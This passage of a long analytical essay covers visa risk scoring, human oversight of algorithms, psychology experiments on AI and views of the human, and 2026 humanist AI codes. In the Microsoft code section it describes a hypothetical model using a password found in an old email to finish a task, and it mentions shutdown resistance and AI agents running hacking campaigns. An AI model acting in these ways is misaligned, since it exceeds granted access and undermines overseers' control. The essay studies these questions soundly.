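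Seven women with offers from British universities challenged the measure. Three were Sudanese medical students displaced by the war, with places at Oxford or University College London. In *R (Sadat & others) -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the High Court judge accepted that the rate did not measure the exact share of students who later claimed asylum. But she held that the Home Office had recognised and explained the rate's limits, and that using it as an indication was within the range of reasonable methods. She dismissed the claims in August.

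The rule involved no learning system, and it left these women worse off than a high risk score would have. With a high score, their cases would have gone to an official who could read their references. The rule made them ineligible, so they could only ask the Home Office for an exception outside its rules. A model that used their grades and scholarships might have produced a fairer result than a table of nationalities did.

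But the women knew why they could not come. The government had put the rule before Parliament, named the countries and explained the statistic, so the students could find one another, hire lawyers and make a judge examine the method. Nadia, however, belongs to a group that exists only inside a model and may disappear at the next update. The objection is right that sorting people by strangers' records is an old practice. But machine learning adds categories that their members cannot recognise and that staff can change without telling anyone. This makes the sorting harder to oppose, whether or not it is more accurate.

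### What European law asks of the official

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal version of the remedy that the control view favours. It does not bind the Home Office, because Britain has left the EU. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, among them systems that authorities use to assess the risk posed by travellers or to help examine visa and asylum applications. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

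- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this at borders. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

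Article 14 is much better than merely requiring a human to approve the result. It would give grounds for objecting to a screen that showed only a colour, and perhaps to a procedure that made disagreeing with the score more work than agreeing. But overseers who are aware of automation bias may still not correct for it, and researchers can test whether they do correct bad advice.

### Do overseers correct the machine?

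The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests, published in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Fair advice reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

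In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The bias in their decisions therefore came from the advice.

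The effort needed to reject a suggestion also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check labels suggested by an AI system. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people sceptical of AI caught more errors. The task was far less serious than an immigration case, but the extra step resembles IPIC's requirement to explain a rejection.

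Other results are more favourable to human oversight. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. The third experiment, with civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination.

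In a Wisconsin trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score in about 1,900 real criminal cases (*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, 2025). Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score would have made the decisions worse.

None of these people were visa officers, and most of them faced no consequences for a bad choice. Together, the experiments still count against the assumption that someone with the power to override a biased system will usually do so, though they do not show that people always defer. The results from the Dutch civil servants suggest that officials can resist biased advice when they know what kind of error to expect, so the Home Office could tell its staff which groups a tool has wrongly flagged in the past.

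### Who can change the category?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, had already questioned this remedy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for it to front-line staff. Green proposed requiring an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the plan.

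The newer experiments mostly support the first part of Green's argument, and the visa cases add another reason to accept it that has little to do with psychology. A Croydon officer who decides 25 red applications a day can discover that one applicant's employer is real, but she cannot see from those files that officials refuse honest people from one country three times as often as honest people from another. That pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. Even with perfect judgment and unlimited time, she would need different information to find it.

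An audit can supply that information. The Home Office could hide the ratings from officials in a random sample of cases and compare their decisions with those made when the ratings are visible. It could also approve a random sample of borderline applicants whom it would normally refuse, and see how many go home on time. Without such approvals, it never learns whether the people it turned away would have complied. Approving them carries some risk, but the present method also harms travellers who never get the chance to prove the rating wrong.

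Someone must have the power to act on an audit's findings. In 2017 the chief inspector warned of confirmation bias in the streaming tool, but the Home Office kept using it for three years, then dropped it within months of a legal challenge. Neal later found that some of the new risk profiles were more than a year overdue for review.

Appeals could help if people knew what to appeal against, but someone IPIC puts at the top of a list may never learn that the system exists. Most people refused permission to visit Britain can also appeal only on human rights grounds. The AI Act will give people a right, with exceptions, to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. That would help Nadia find a wrong fact in her record. If the record is correct and she merely resembles people who overstayed, an explanation gives her something to dispute,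 but only a court or a legislature could require the authority to stop using the resemblance.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities screening air passengers against terrorism and serious crime must use criteria set in advance. This excludes self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention. The ruling protects almost exactly what Amoore fears losing, a rule that someone has to write down and defend. The AI Act also bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It permits risk assessment at borders, subject to safeguards such as Article 14.

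A ban can target the category itself, but it lasts only as long as the political will behind it. The Home Office stopped using nationality to sort visitors in August 2020 and resumed within 15 months, with a minister's authorisation. That decision was public, but the Home Office still withholds details of how IPIC ranks people. It argues that people could use the information to avoid enforcement, and the ICO accepted this. Some secrecy may be necessary to catch people who would otherwise disappear. But the Home Office could publish the broad categories and their error rates without revealing the exact conditions. Until it does, an official can reject a recommendation, but neither Parliament nor the person named in it can properly dispute the rule behind it.

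## Experiments on whether AI changes how people see the human

Psychologists have begun to test whether AI changes what people believe about human beings in general. They usually show one group something about AI and another group something else, then compare how the two groups describe or treat humans.

### Moving the goalposts

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the question at Stanford when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that they noticed people who discussed such results seemed defensive and soon turned to what AI could not yet do. Social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others, suggested a reason. Monin said that humans pointed to language, reason and logic to distinguish themselves from animals. Those traits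 no longer work as well for distinguishing humans from machines.

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI shared ten, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people supported this division, although they rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, even computation.

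In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about what makes trees remarkable, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin had also expected this group to rate the shared attributes lower, but it did not.

The pair ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in all, according to their article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. In one, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Another addressed the worry that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

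The direction of the change is therefore fairly well supported, but with samples this large, even very small changes can be statistically significant. With 400 people in each group, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) is enough. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading, so we do not know whether they would answer the same way a week later.

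The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and Santoro and Monin wondered whether people who now use such tools every day would still react. Having a personality may also seem less distinctively human now than it did when they wrote their list. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* describes the first machine to pass this test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. The paper points out that a machine's success depends on people's changing ideas of both humans and machines.

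### Is thinking still essential to being human?

In China, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 920 people for *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*. They found the result that Santoro and Monin had expected but failed to find. The experiments concerned *agency*, psychologists' term for the capacity to think, plan and act, as opposed to *experience*, the capacity to feel.

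In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, a second read that robots such as the Roomba had very little, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated abilities such as planning and communication from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 in the ChatGPT group, 5.20 in the Roomba group and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. The ChatGPT and Roomba groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations, which means a random person from the ChatGPT group would give a lower rating than a random person from the Roomba group about two times in three.

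A second experiment found a similar drop for agency but no change for experience, which both groups rated above 6. Xu and colleagues think people rate agency lower because they feel the line between humans and machines is fading. But in their analysis, this feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the drop. When they induced this feeling directly in the third experiment, the rating fell by just 0.21 points.

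A more serious doubt is that the scale has robots at one end. Someone who has just read that robots can plan may choose a lower number because they now think planning is essential to robots, while still thinking it matters as much to humans as before. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no drop. Xu and colleagues argue instead that the results conflict because earlier studies used abilities machines have long had, such as computation and detecting sounds. That is only partly right, since Santoro and Monin's list also included language, logic and communication.

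If the Chinese result holds up on a better scale, it will also matter for the control view, because people who no longer see planning and deciding as central to being human might object less when a machine takes over a decision. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that people in other cultures might respond differently.

### Do humanlike machines make people treat others worse?

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied how people treat each other after seeing a machine that appears to have feelings. They reasoned that people credit such a machine with something like a human mind and therefore see machines and humans as more alike. But people still rate the machine's mind well below a human's, so the comparison raises their opinion of the machine and lowers their opinion of humans.

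| People | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | After the dance, more support for harsh treatment of workers (3.04 against 2.64 out of 7) |
| 451 | The same videos, with an ordinary or a superhuman description of the robot | After the dance, people seemed less human if the robot was ordinary and more human if it was superhuman |
| 651 | A description of an AI therapist, a medical diagnosis program or a survey tool | Only the therapist made people seem less human |
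| 280 | An article on AI's emotional skills, or on its emotional limits | After reading about the skills, a lower humanness rating for an average person (78 against 83 out of 100) |
| 331 | A virtual assistant that responds to customers' emotions, or one that summarises their details | With the emotional assistant, fewer people gave a bonus to support staff's mental health (37% against 50%) |

The harsh treatment in the first study included giving factory workers shakes instead of meals, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. In the fourth study, participants also read about poor working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card as a possible prize. Among those who had read about AI's emotional skills, 65 percent chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of the others.

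Kim and McGill registered all five studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards, and their results were consistent across the studies. Feeling threatened by the robot did not explain the results. But the differences are small, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and several were barely statistically significant. Even participants who had read about emotionally skilled AI placed an average person far closer to "fully developed" human than to "pure object".

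The two choices involving real money could have other explanations. Someone impressed by an article on AI might prefer a gift card from a technology company. Someone who reads that an assistant can meet customers' emotional needs might conclude that the human staff will have fewer angry callers and need less support. Kim and McGill's statistical analysis links the choices to lower ratings of people's humanness, but it cannot fully exclude these explanations.

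The second study is the most interesting for the redefinition view. When both robots were described as having X-ray and infrared vision, participants saw other people as more human after watching the dancing robot than after watching the parkour robot. A machine that is obviously unlike us seems to make us notice what people have in common. A company could change the effect by presenting its product differently. Kim and McGill also suggest that companies tell customers clearly when they are about to speak to a real person.

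In their third study, the diagnosis program seemed intelligent but not emotional, and it had no effect on how participants saw other people. A targeting program or a visa score is much more like the diagnosis program than like the therapist, so the studies are of limited use for understanding weapons and borders. If such systems dehumanise people, they probably do it in some other way.

### Later studies and missing effects

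Kim and McGill write that brief exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently". Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied a longer period in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot made no significant difference to participants' social health or relationships.

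Participants who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human said it had affected their relationships more. But these effects were self-reported, and the measure counted helpful and harmful ones alike. Guingrich and Graziano also didn't ask how human other people seemed, so their result does not contradict Kim and McGill's. With about 90 people in each group, they could easily have missed effects as small as those in the table.

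A single conversation may change even less. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues gave some of their 220 participants a short conversation with one. As the title of their paper, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, indicates, this did not change people's feelings about AI as a whole. Kim and McGill's effect requires a much larger shift, in which an impression of one machine changes how someone sees people in general.

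Other studies do find a link between attitudes to machines and attitudes to people, but they often cannot show which causes which. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who saw human qualities in objects were more likely to dehumanise other people. A third factor, such as loneliness, could produce both tendencies.

Fear of robots may also make people less generous. In a 2017 European survey of 27,901 people, those who felt more threatened by robots scored lower on an index of donations, according to *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (2025). In an earlier version, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) report that the threat mainly reduces generosity towards outsiders. This is close to what worries defenders of the redefinition view, because it concerns who counts as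 one of us. But poorer people may both fear robots more and have less to give, so the survey alone is weak evidence that fear reduces giving.

In July 2026, *Responsible Personalisation*, a review of robots that adapt to their users, still described dehumanisation as a risk supported mostly by conceptual arguments, with limited direct evidence. More evidence may soon come from the Oxford Internet Institute's project *The social effects of AI interaction*, which is due to finish in December 2026. It examines whether language models change how people see others, including their beliefs about men and women, and whether people then help or harm those others.

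### Human limits in Go and mathematics

People's performance can also change after they encounter a machine that outperforms them, and Go has an unusually good record of this. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished experts because hardly any human would have considered it.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. If the player's move leaves a 49 percent chance and the program's choice would leave 52 percent, the player loses three percentage points. A smaller loss means a better decision. To measure novelty, the researchers looked at how early in a game a player made a move that departed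 from all earlier games on record.

Scientific American reported that the quality of human Go players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also introduced new moves earlier in their games. New moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

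During those 66 level years, professionals seem to have reached the limit of what they were teaching each other, though an observer might have taken it for the limit of human ability. Shin and colleagues compared play before and after AlphaGo without a control group, so other changes in training could have contributed to the improvement. A program also judged the moves, so players who copied programs would score well. But strong programs reliably beat people, so playing more like them is probably a real improvement.

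The Go result supports part of Amoore's claim that working with a learning machine changes the person. Professionals train with programs but play tournament games without them, so the machine has changed how they judge a position even when they aren't using it. Nobody lost control over a decision, and most players would call the change an improvement. But a game of Go has a clear winner, so players can check whether the machine's advice is good. A visa officer who learns from a risk score seldom finds out whether an applicant she refused would have gone home on time.

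Mathematicians had a similar shock on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checked code. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thought the proof might be mathematics' own Move 37, and Pagel (2026) asked in the title of a post, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* One answer is that mathematicians should concentrate on understanding. Terence Tao had argued that summer for giving less prestige to whoever proves something first and more to "proof digestion", which includes explaining and checking results. De Toffoli and Duede,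 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that a proof must give people insight. The journalist Elise Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is changing this. These responses resemble Santoro and Monin's result, in that people are placing more value on what the machine has not yet given them. But they come from a few prominent people, and mathematicians cared about understanding long before AI. In the 1970s, many complained that a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem did not help them understand it.

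### What would count against the redefinition view?

The psychological experiments measure beliefs about how human someone is. Amoore's claim is mainly about the categories and thresholds inside systems, which can change while everyone's beliefs stay the same. For example, an official can believe that Nadia, the pharmacist in the visa example, is as human as anyone else and still refuse her because of her score. The experiments therefore cannot confirm Amoore's claim, and it could be true even if none of them had found an effect.

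The experiments also point in different directions. Depending on the experiment, people who had encountered AI rated feelings and relationships as more essential to being human, rated planning as less essential, or saw other people as less human. People who encountered a superhuman robot saw other people as more human. If each of these results counts as a redefinition of the human, no experiment could count against the view that machines redefine the human. Defenders of that view need to say beforehand which change they expect, and in whom.

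The strongest evidence against the claim about beliefs would be a long trial in several countries that found no effect. Researchers could randomly assign people to use an AI system for some months or to do without it, then compare how they rate human traits and how they treat others. They would need about 1,600 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If a trial of that size found no difference, the effects in the shorter studies would look either temporary or too small to matter much.

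The experiments on recruiters and civil servants do not settle Amoore's claim about the human in the loop, because they measured decisions that people made while they could see the machine's advice. To test the claim, an immigration office could randomly assign new officers to work with or without risk scores for a year, then ask all of them to judge the same files without scores. If both groups made the same decisions, it would be hard to argue that working with the machine had changed the officers.

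The office could also compare the applicants the system flags with those experienced officers would pick out without it. If the two lists were nearly the same, the system would only be applying the officers' old categories faster. Those categories might still be unjust, but the system would not have redefined the applicants.

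## Codes and declarations that put humans first

Some companies and campaigners have begun to write rules for AI that include an idea of what it means to be human. The rules mostly cover general-purpose systems, which can write software, give advice or carry out errands online, rather than machines built for one task. Two documents from 2026 start from the claim that people come first.

### Microsoft's draft code

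On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft opens with the premise that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and adds that technology exists to advance human civilization and flourishing.

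Microsoft's code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and completing its task. Reuters reports that a model must treat any violation of the code as a failure. Suppose a firm asks a model to move its customer records to a new database by midnight. The model lacks a password, but it could finish on time by using one it finds in an employee's old email. If using that password breaks the code, the model has failed even if it meets the deadline, so it should stop and tell someone.

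*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes red lines that neither users nor operators (the businesses that deploy a model) can override. A model may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or use deception to evade oversight. It must make its reasoning visible and stay within the bounds its operator requests.

Microsoft's code of conduct does not yet govern a working model. The company opened a six-week consultation on it and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The revision is meant to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows yet how reliably training can make a model follow it.

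The opening premise ranks people without describing them. Suleyman's earlier post, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, is more specific about the machine. He rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" in favour of AI that works within limits and keeps humanity in control. In the post, the human is whoever the machine serves and whoever can stop it. This minimal idea of the human is useful to a company with customers all over the world, because they can accept it without agreeing about human nature.

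### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The second document, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives a much fuller picture in 33 principles. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, promoted it on behalf of a coalition that, according to Dawn, includes the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, which may be why such a mixed group could sign one text.

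The coalition opposes a "race to replace" people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and wants to protect "family, friendship, faith communities, and local connections". It sees people as having childhoods and depending on others, quite unlike the self-owning individual whom Hayles criticised in 1999. The section on liberty, however, contains familiar liberal rights.

The two documents overlap on shutdown but disagree about *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

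| Subject | Microsoft's draft code | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Microsoft's own models | The whole AI industry |
| Superintelligence | Microsoft wants to build it, within limits | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| Shutdown | A model never resists authorised people | Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems |
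| Expansion | A model does not widen its own goals, and any sub-agents keep to limits at least as strict | Developers do not build systems that can copy themselves or improve themselves autonomously |

The control view accounts for the first group of principles, which includes a demand for meaningful human control. But the coalition also has a conservative worry about redefinition. It fears that machines will displace a human way of life that people already know and value, whereas Amoore doubts that what it means to be human was ever so settled.

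One principle would give people some control over the systems that sort them, through a right to access, correct and delete their personal data, including data in "AI training sets, and derived inferences". Nadia, the pharmacist in the visa example, could see the inference that she might overstay and have it deleted. She could not delete the pattern behind it, because that comes from other travellers' records.

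Under the coalition's principle on personhood, lawmakers must not grant AI systems legal personhood, and developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". The second half implies that a machine could deserve personhood, so the coalition does not treat being a person and being human as the same thing. If a developer built such a machine by accident, lawmakers would still have to deny it the legal personhood it deserved.

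The declaration's aims seem popular. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026 and reported that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. Respondents saw pairs of opposing statements. That format can show which side people prefer but reveals little about what they would give up for it, such as a cheaper service or a faster diagnosis.

### Whose humanity?

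The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter would ask whom the word "people" covers. In her 2003 essay *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, she argues that European thinkers defined the human by one kind of person. From the Renaissance, this was the rational citizen, and Europeans cast the peoples they conquered and enslaved as irrational. From the nineteenth century, it was the economically successful organism, and they cast the poor and the colonised as people whom evolution had not selected. Wynter calls this figure "Man" and thinks it is still treated as representing all humans.

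In an earlier open letter, *"No Humans Involved"* (1994), Wynter discussed reports that officials in Los Angeles used the abbreviation N.H.I., for "no humans involved", for cases concerning the rights of young, jobless Black men. The officials had full control, with no machine sorting the men, and they used the abbreviation to tell their colleagues how little a case mattered.

Two parts of Microsoft's opening premise are open to this criticism. First, it aims to advance "human civilization" but needs to explain whose, because European empires used the word "civilization" to rank peoples and justify ruling them. Second, it holds that people matter more than AI, but only a small fraction of those people have authority over a model. For example, a model used by an immigration ministry could follow the shutdown and obedience rules perfectly, staying within the ministry's instructions, showing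 its reasoning and stopping when told to. It could still mark applicants from a list of suspect countries as high risk because the ministry asked it to. The applicants, who are also human, would have no authority over the model.

On Wynter's account, the codes would have to specify whose flourishing counts and give people some say over the categories a system sorts them into. This objection is serious, and accepting it does not require giving up on the human. Her essay's subtitle begins "Towards the Human, After Man", and she wants a fuller humanism that no longer treats one group as all of humanity.

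The philosopher Rosi Braidotti goes further in *The Posthuman* (2013), where she takes Leonardo's drawing of a perfectly proportioned man in a circle as the emblem of an ideal that shut out women, colonised peoples and anyone whose body did not fit. She also distrusts appeals to a humanity united by fear, because people do not share the danger equally. The declaration opens with such an appeal, to a humanity that "faces a fork in the road", but a warehouse worker whom a robot may replace is in more danger than an investor in the robot's maker.

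Braidotti would also object to placing people above everything else, since her ethics extends to all living things. A code in that spirit would make developers account for the water and land their data centres use. That could be a sensible duty for a company, but it would be dangerous to instruct a model to weigh other forms of life against its operator's orders, because the model would then have a reason to resist being switched off. Such an instruction would also be much harder to test than a rule about shutdown.

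### Independence as the ideal

The coalition wants AI to "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users, but disability scholars have long argued about what empowerment means. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers about technology and disabled people's social lives, published from 2011 to 2025. It found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean doing things without help, when it should mean acting on one's own values and interests.

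People considered independent also rely on a great deal of help. A woman who uses a powered wheelchair needs paved roads, electricity and someone to repair the chair. Disabled people also don't always want to do a task alone. Jang and colleagues cite research in which wheelchair users sometimes preferred to have a carer do a task because using the device took more effort than it was worth.

Relying on others is also risky, because helpers can take over. Jang and colleagues therefore propose *relational sovereignty*, a disabled person's recognised power to choose between independence and interdependence, and to decide on what terms. She can exercise this power by accepting help on her own terms, but she lacks it if she manages alone because nobody will help her. They would replace the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?"

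A man might speak through a device in which a language model finishes his sentences. A designer who wants to avoid enfeebling him might make him spell out more words himself. If he would rather save his strength for the conversation, this attempt to protect his independence makes his life harder. The operator's authority over the model can also work against him. If his care home is the operator, it could tell the model to avoid complaints about the staff, and a model that keeps strictly to its operator's bounds would comply. The device would be under human control, but the care home would have that control instead of him.

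The codes could accommodate this criticism fairly easily. The coalition already says that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", which supports the man's choice to let the model finish his sentences. Microsoft could add that operators may not use an assistive product against the person who depends on it. The codes would then provide for better human control, because the person whose life is at stake would have more of it.

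### People among other thinking systems

In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), Hayles returned to the place of the human and proposed an "integrated cognitive framework" that covers bacteria, plants, animals, people and some forms of AI. She defines cognition as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning, which does not require consciousness. A bacterium that senses sugar and swims towards it is cognitive in this sense, as is a person reading a map, but a stone rolling downhill is not.

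Reece likes the Microsoft code because it rejects the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. Hayles would think this the wrong comparison because it depends on a hierarchy with people at the top. In her framework, people live in symbiosis with other cognitive systems and cannot do without many of them, and the belief that human intelligence is separate from other kinds has helped to cause an ecological crisis.

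This would change how the codes describe AI. The coalition calls for "controllable AI tools", but a language model, unlike a hammer, in some sense interprets what its owner wants. Developers would have to find out how a model interprets an instruction as well as whether it obeys. They would also need to take care in applying the rule that a model must communicate in ways people can understand, since a system that has learned from text without a body may give a clear explanation that does not match how it reached its answer.

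Hayles's framework also complicates the coalition's complaint about an "influential fringe" that wants to alter humanity. The declaration links to *The Merge*, a 2017 essay in which Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that humans had already begun to merge with machines. Hayles has said something similar about people and their technologies for decades, though she doesn't share Altman's hope of keeping up with AI. If technology has always altered people, alteration itself cannot be the problem. A hearing implant alters a patient who chooses it and an employee whose employer requires it, but the two cases differ in who decides.

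However, the framework does not determine who may switch off whom. A reader of Hayles could accept that a model thinks in some sense and still insist on an off switch, just as a doctor can accept that bacteria interpret their surroundings and still prescribe an antibiotic. Her argument weakens the claim that people should be in charge because they alone can think, but Microsoft's premise does not rest on that claim.

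### Humanists who worry about redefinition

Some critics share the worry about redefinition and remain humanists. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors. A model trained on the records people leave behind reflects their dominant patterns, so it projects the past onto the future. The reflection is so convincing that people may start to see themselves as the same kind of thing, a slower and less accurate prediction machine. Vallor borrows from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that human beings have to keep making themselves, which people would stop doing if they took their character from the mirror.

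Vallor has also criticised the word "superhuman" for machines that outperform people at tasks, because it reduces a human being to a list of outputs. Microsoft's code is open to the same criticism because it contains a forecast that superintelligent systems will surpass human performance in most tasks within a decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). On Vallor's view, a humanist code should not measure people and machines on one scale of performance and then promise that people will stay in charge even though they score lower.

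The point about language is fair, but the scale measures real abilities. A machine that is better than any person at breaking into computers is dangerous whatever it is called. The comparison with a mirror also fits a model that imitates old text better than it fits AlphaGo and its move 37.

The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger are more concerned with habits. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), they reverse the Turing test and ask when an environment leads people to behave like simple machines. Their best example is the online contract. Nobody can negotiate the terms and hardly anyone reads them, so people learn to click "I agree" as soon as the button appears. The company has designed a situation where their response is almost automatic.

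This argument applies to codes that rely on human approval. If an AI agent asked its user for permission 200 times a day and she spent five seconds on each request, she would spend less than 17 minutes a day on all of them. She would probably end up like the targeting officer who clicked "accept" on Maven's suggestions, because a rule intended to keep her in charge would have trained her to stop deciding. Frischmann and Selinger want people to have some freedom from environments that engineer their responses, and they see value in deliberate friction. A developer could ask for fewer approvals and make each one take more thought, and could also occasionally insert an obviously bad request and count how many users approve it.

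Vallor, Frischmann and Selinger all think people have capacities worth keeping, such as judgment and self-restraint, so they can say plainly why it is bad for a person to become more like a machine. A posthumanist who holds that people have always been part machine has more trouble explaining the loss. But if capacities such as practical judgment define the human, a person with a severe intellectual disability seems to count for less. Humanists can avoid this by treating judgment as something worth protecting where it exists, not as a test of who counts.

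### What the defenders can answer

Defenders of the codes can point out that someone must be able to stop a powerful agent, whatever theory of the human is correct. Microsoft justified its draft partly by recent "large scale, highly coordinated, and persistent hacking campaigns" by AI agents, in a statement that Woollacott quotes. If such an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the patients need someone to shut it down, whether they are bounded individuals or composites of body and technology.

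That reply is convincing, and none of the objections above gives a good reason to remove the off switch. But it supports only part of the codes, because an off switch does not determine what the agent may do while it is running or who may switch it off. Microsoft wrote its code for itself, whereas the coalition wants independent oversight, "not industry self-regulation", of highly autonomous systems whose controllability is in doubt. Independent oversight is a better answer to Wynter because an outside body can hear from people who are neither operators nor users.

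The coalition also wants democratic support for decisions about AI's role in society. This would make companies answer to the public, but a majority can vote for rules that harm outsiders. For example, the British rule that barred students from four countries went before Parliament, where those students had no vote.

People without a vote need rights that do not depend on citizenship, and the idea of the human, though contested, is useful for defining such rights. In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, consulted thinkers from many traditions about a universal declaration of rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that they could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948 without settling what a human being is.

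Excluded people have also claimed the word for themselves. In 1968, Black sanitation workers on strike in Memphis carried signs that read "I Am a Man". They used an ideal against the people who had excluded them from it, which would have been much harder if they had first rejected the ideal. Wynter could reply that the strikers had to ask for recognition in terms that others had set, and that "man" left out the women who worked beside their families to keep the strike going. Both points are good reasons to keep revising the idea, but they do not show that the strikers would have done better without it.

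Nadia is in a similar position. Her right to appeal on human rights grounds is narrow, but it does not depend on her being British or resembling travellers who went home on time.
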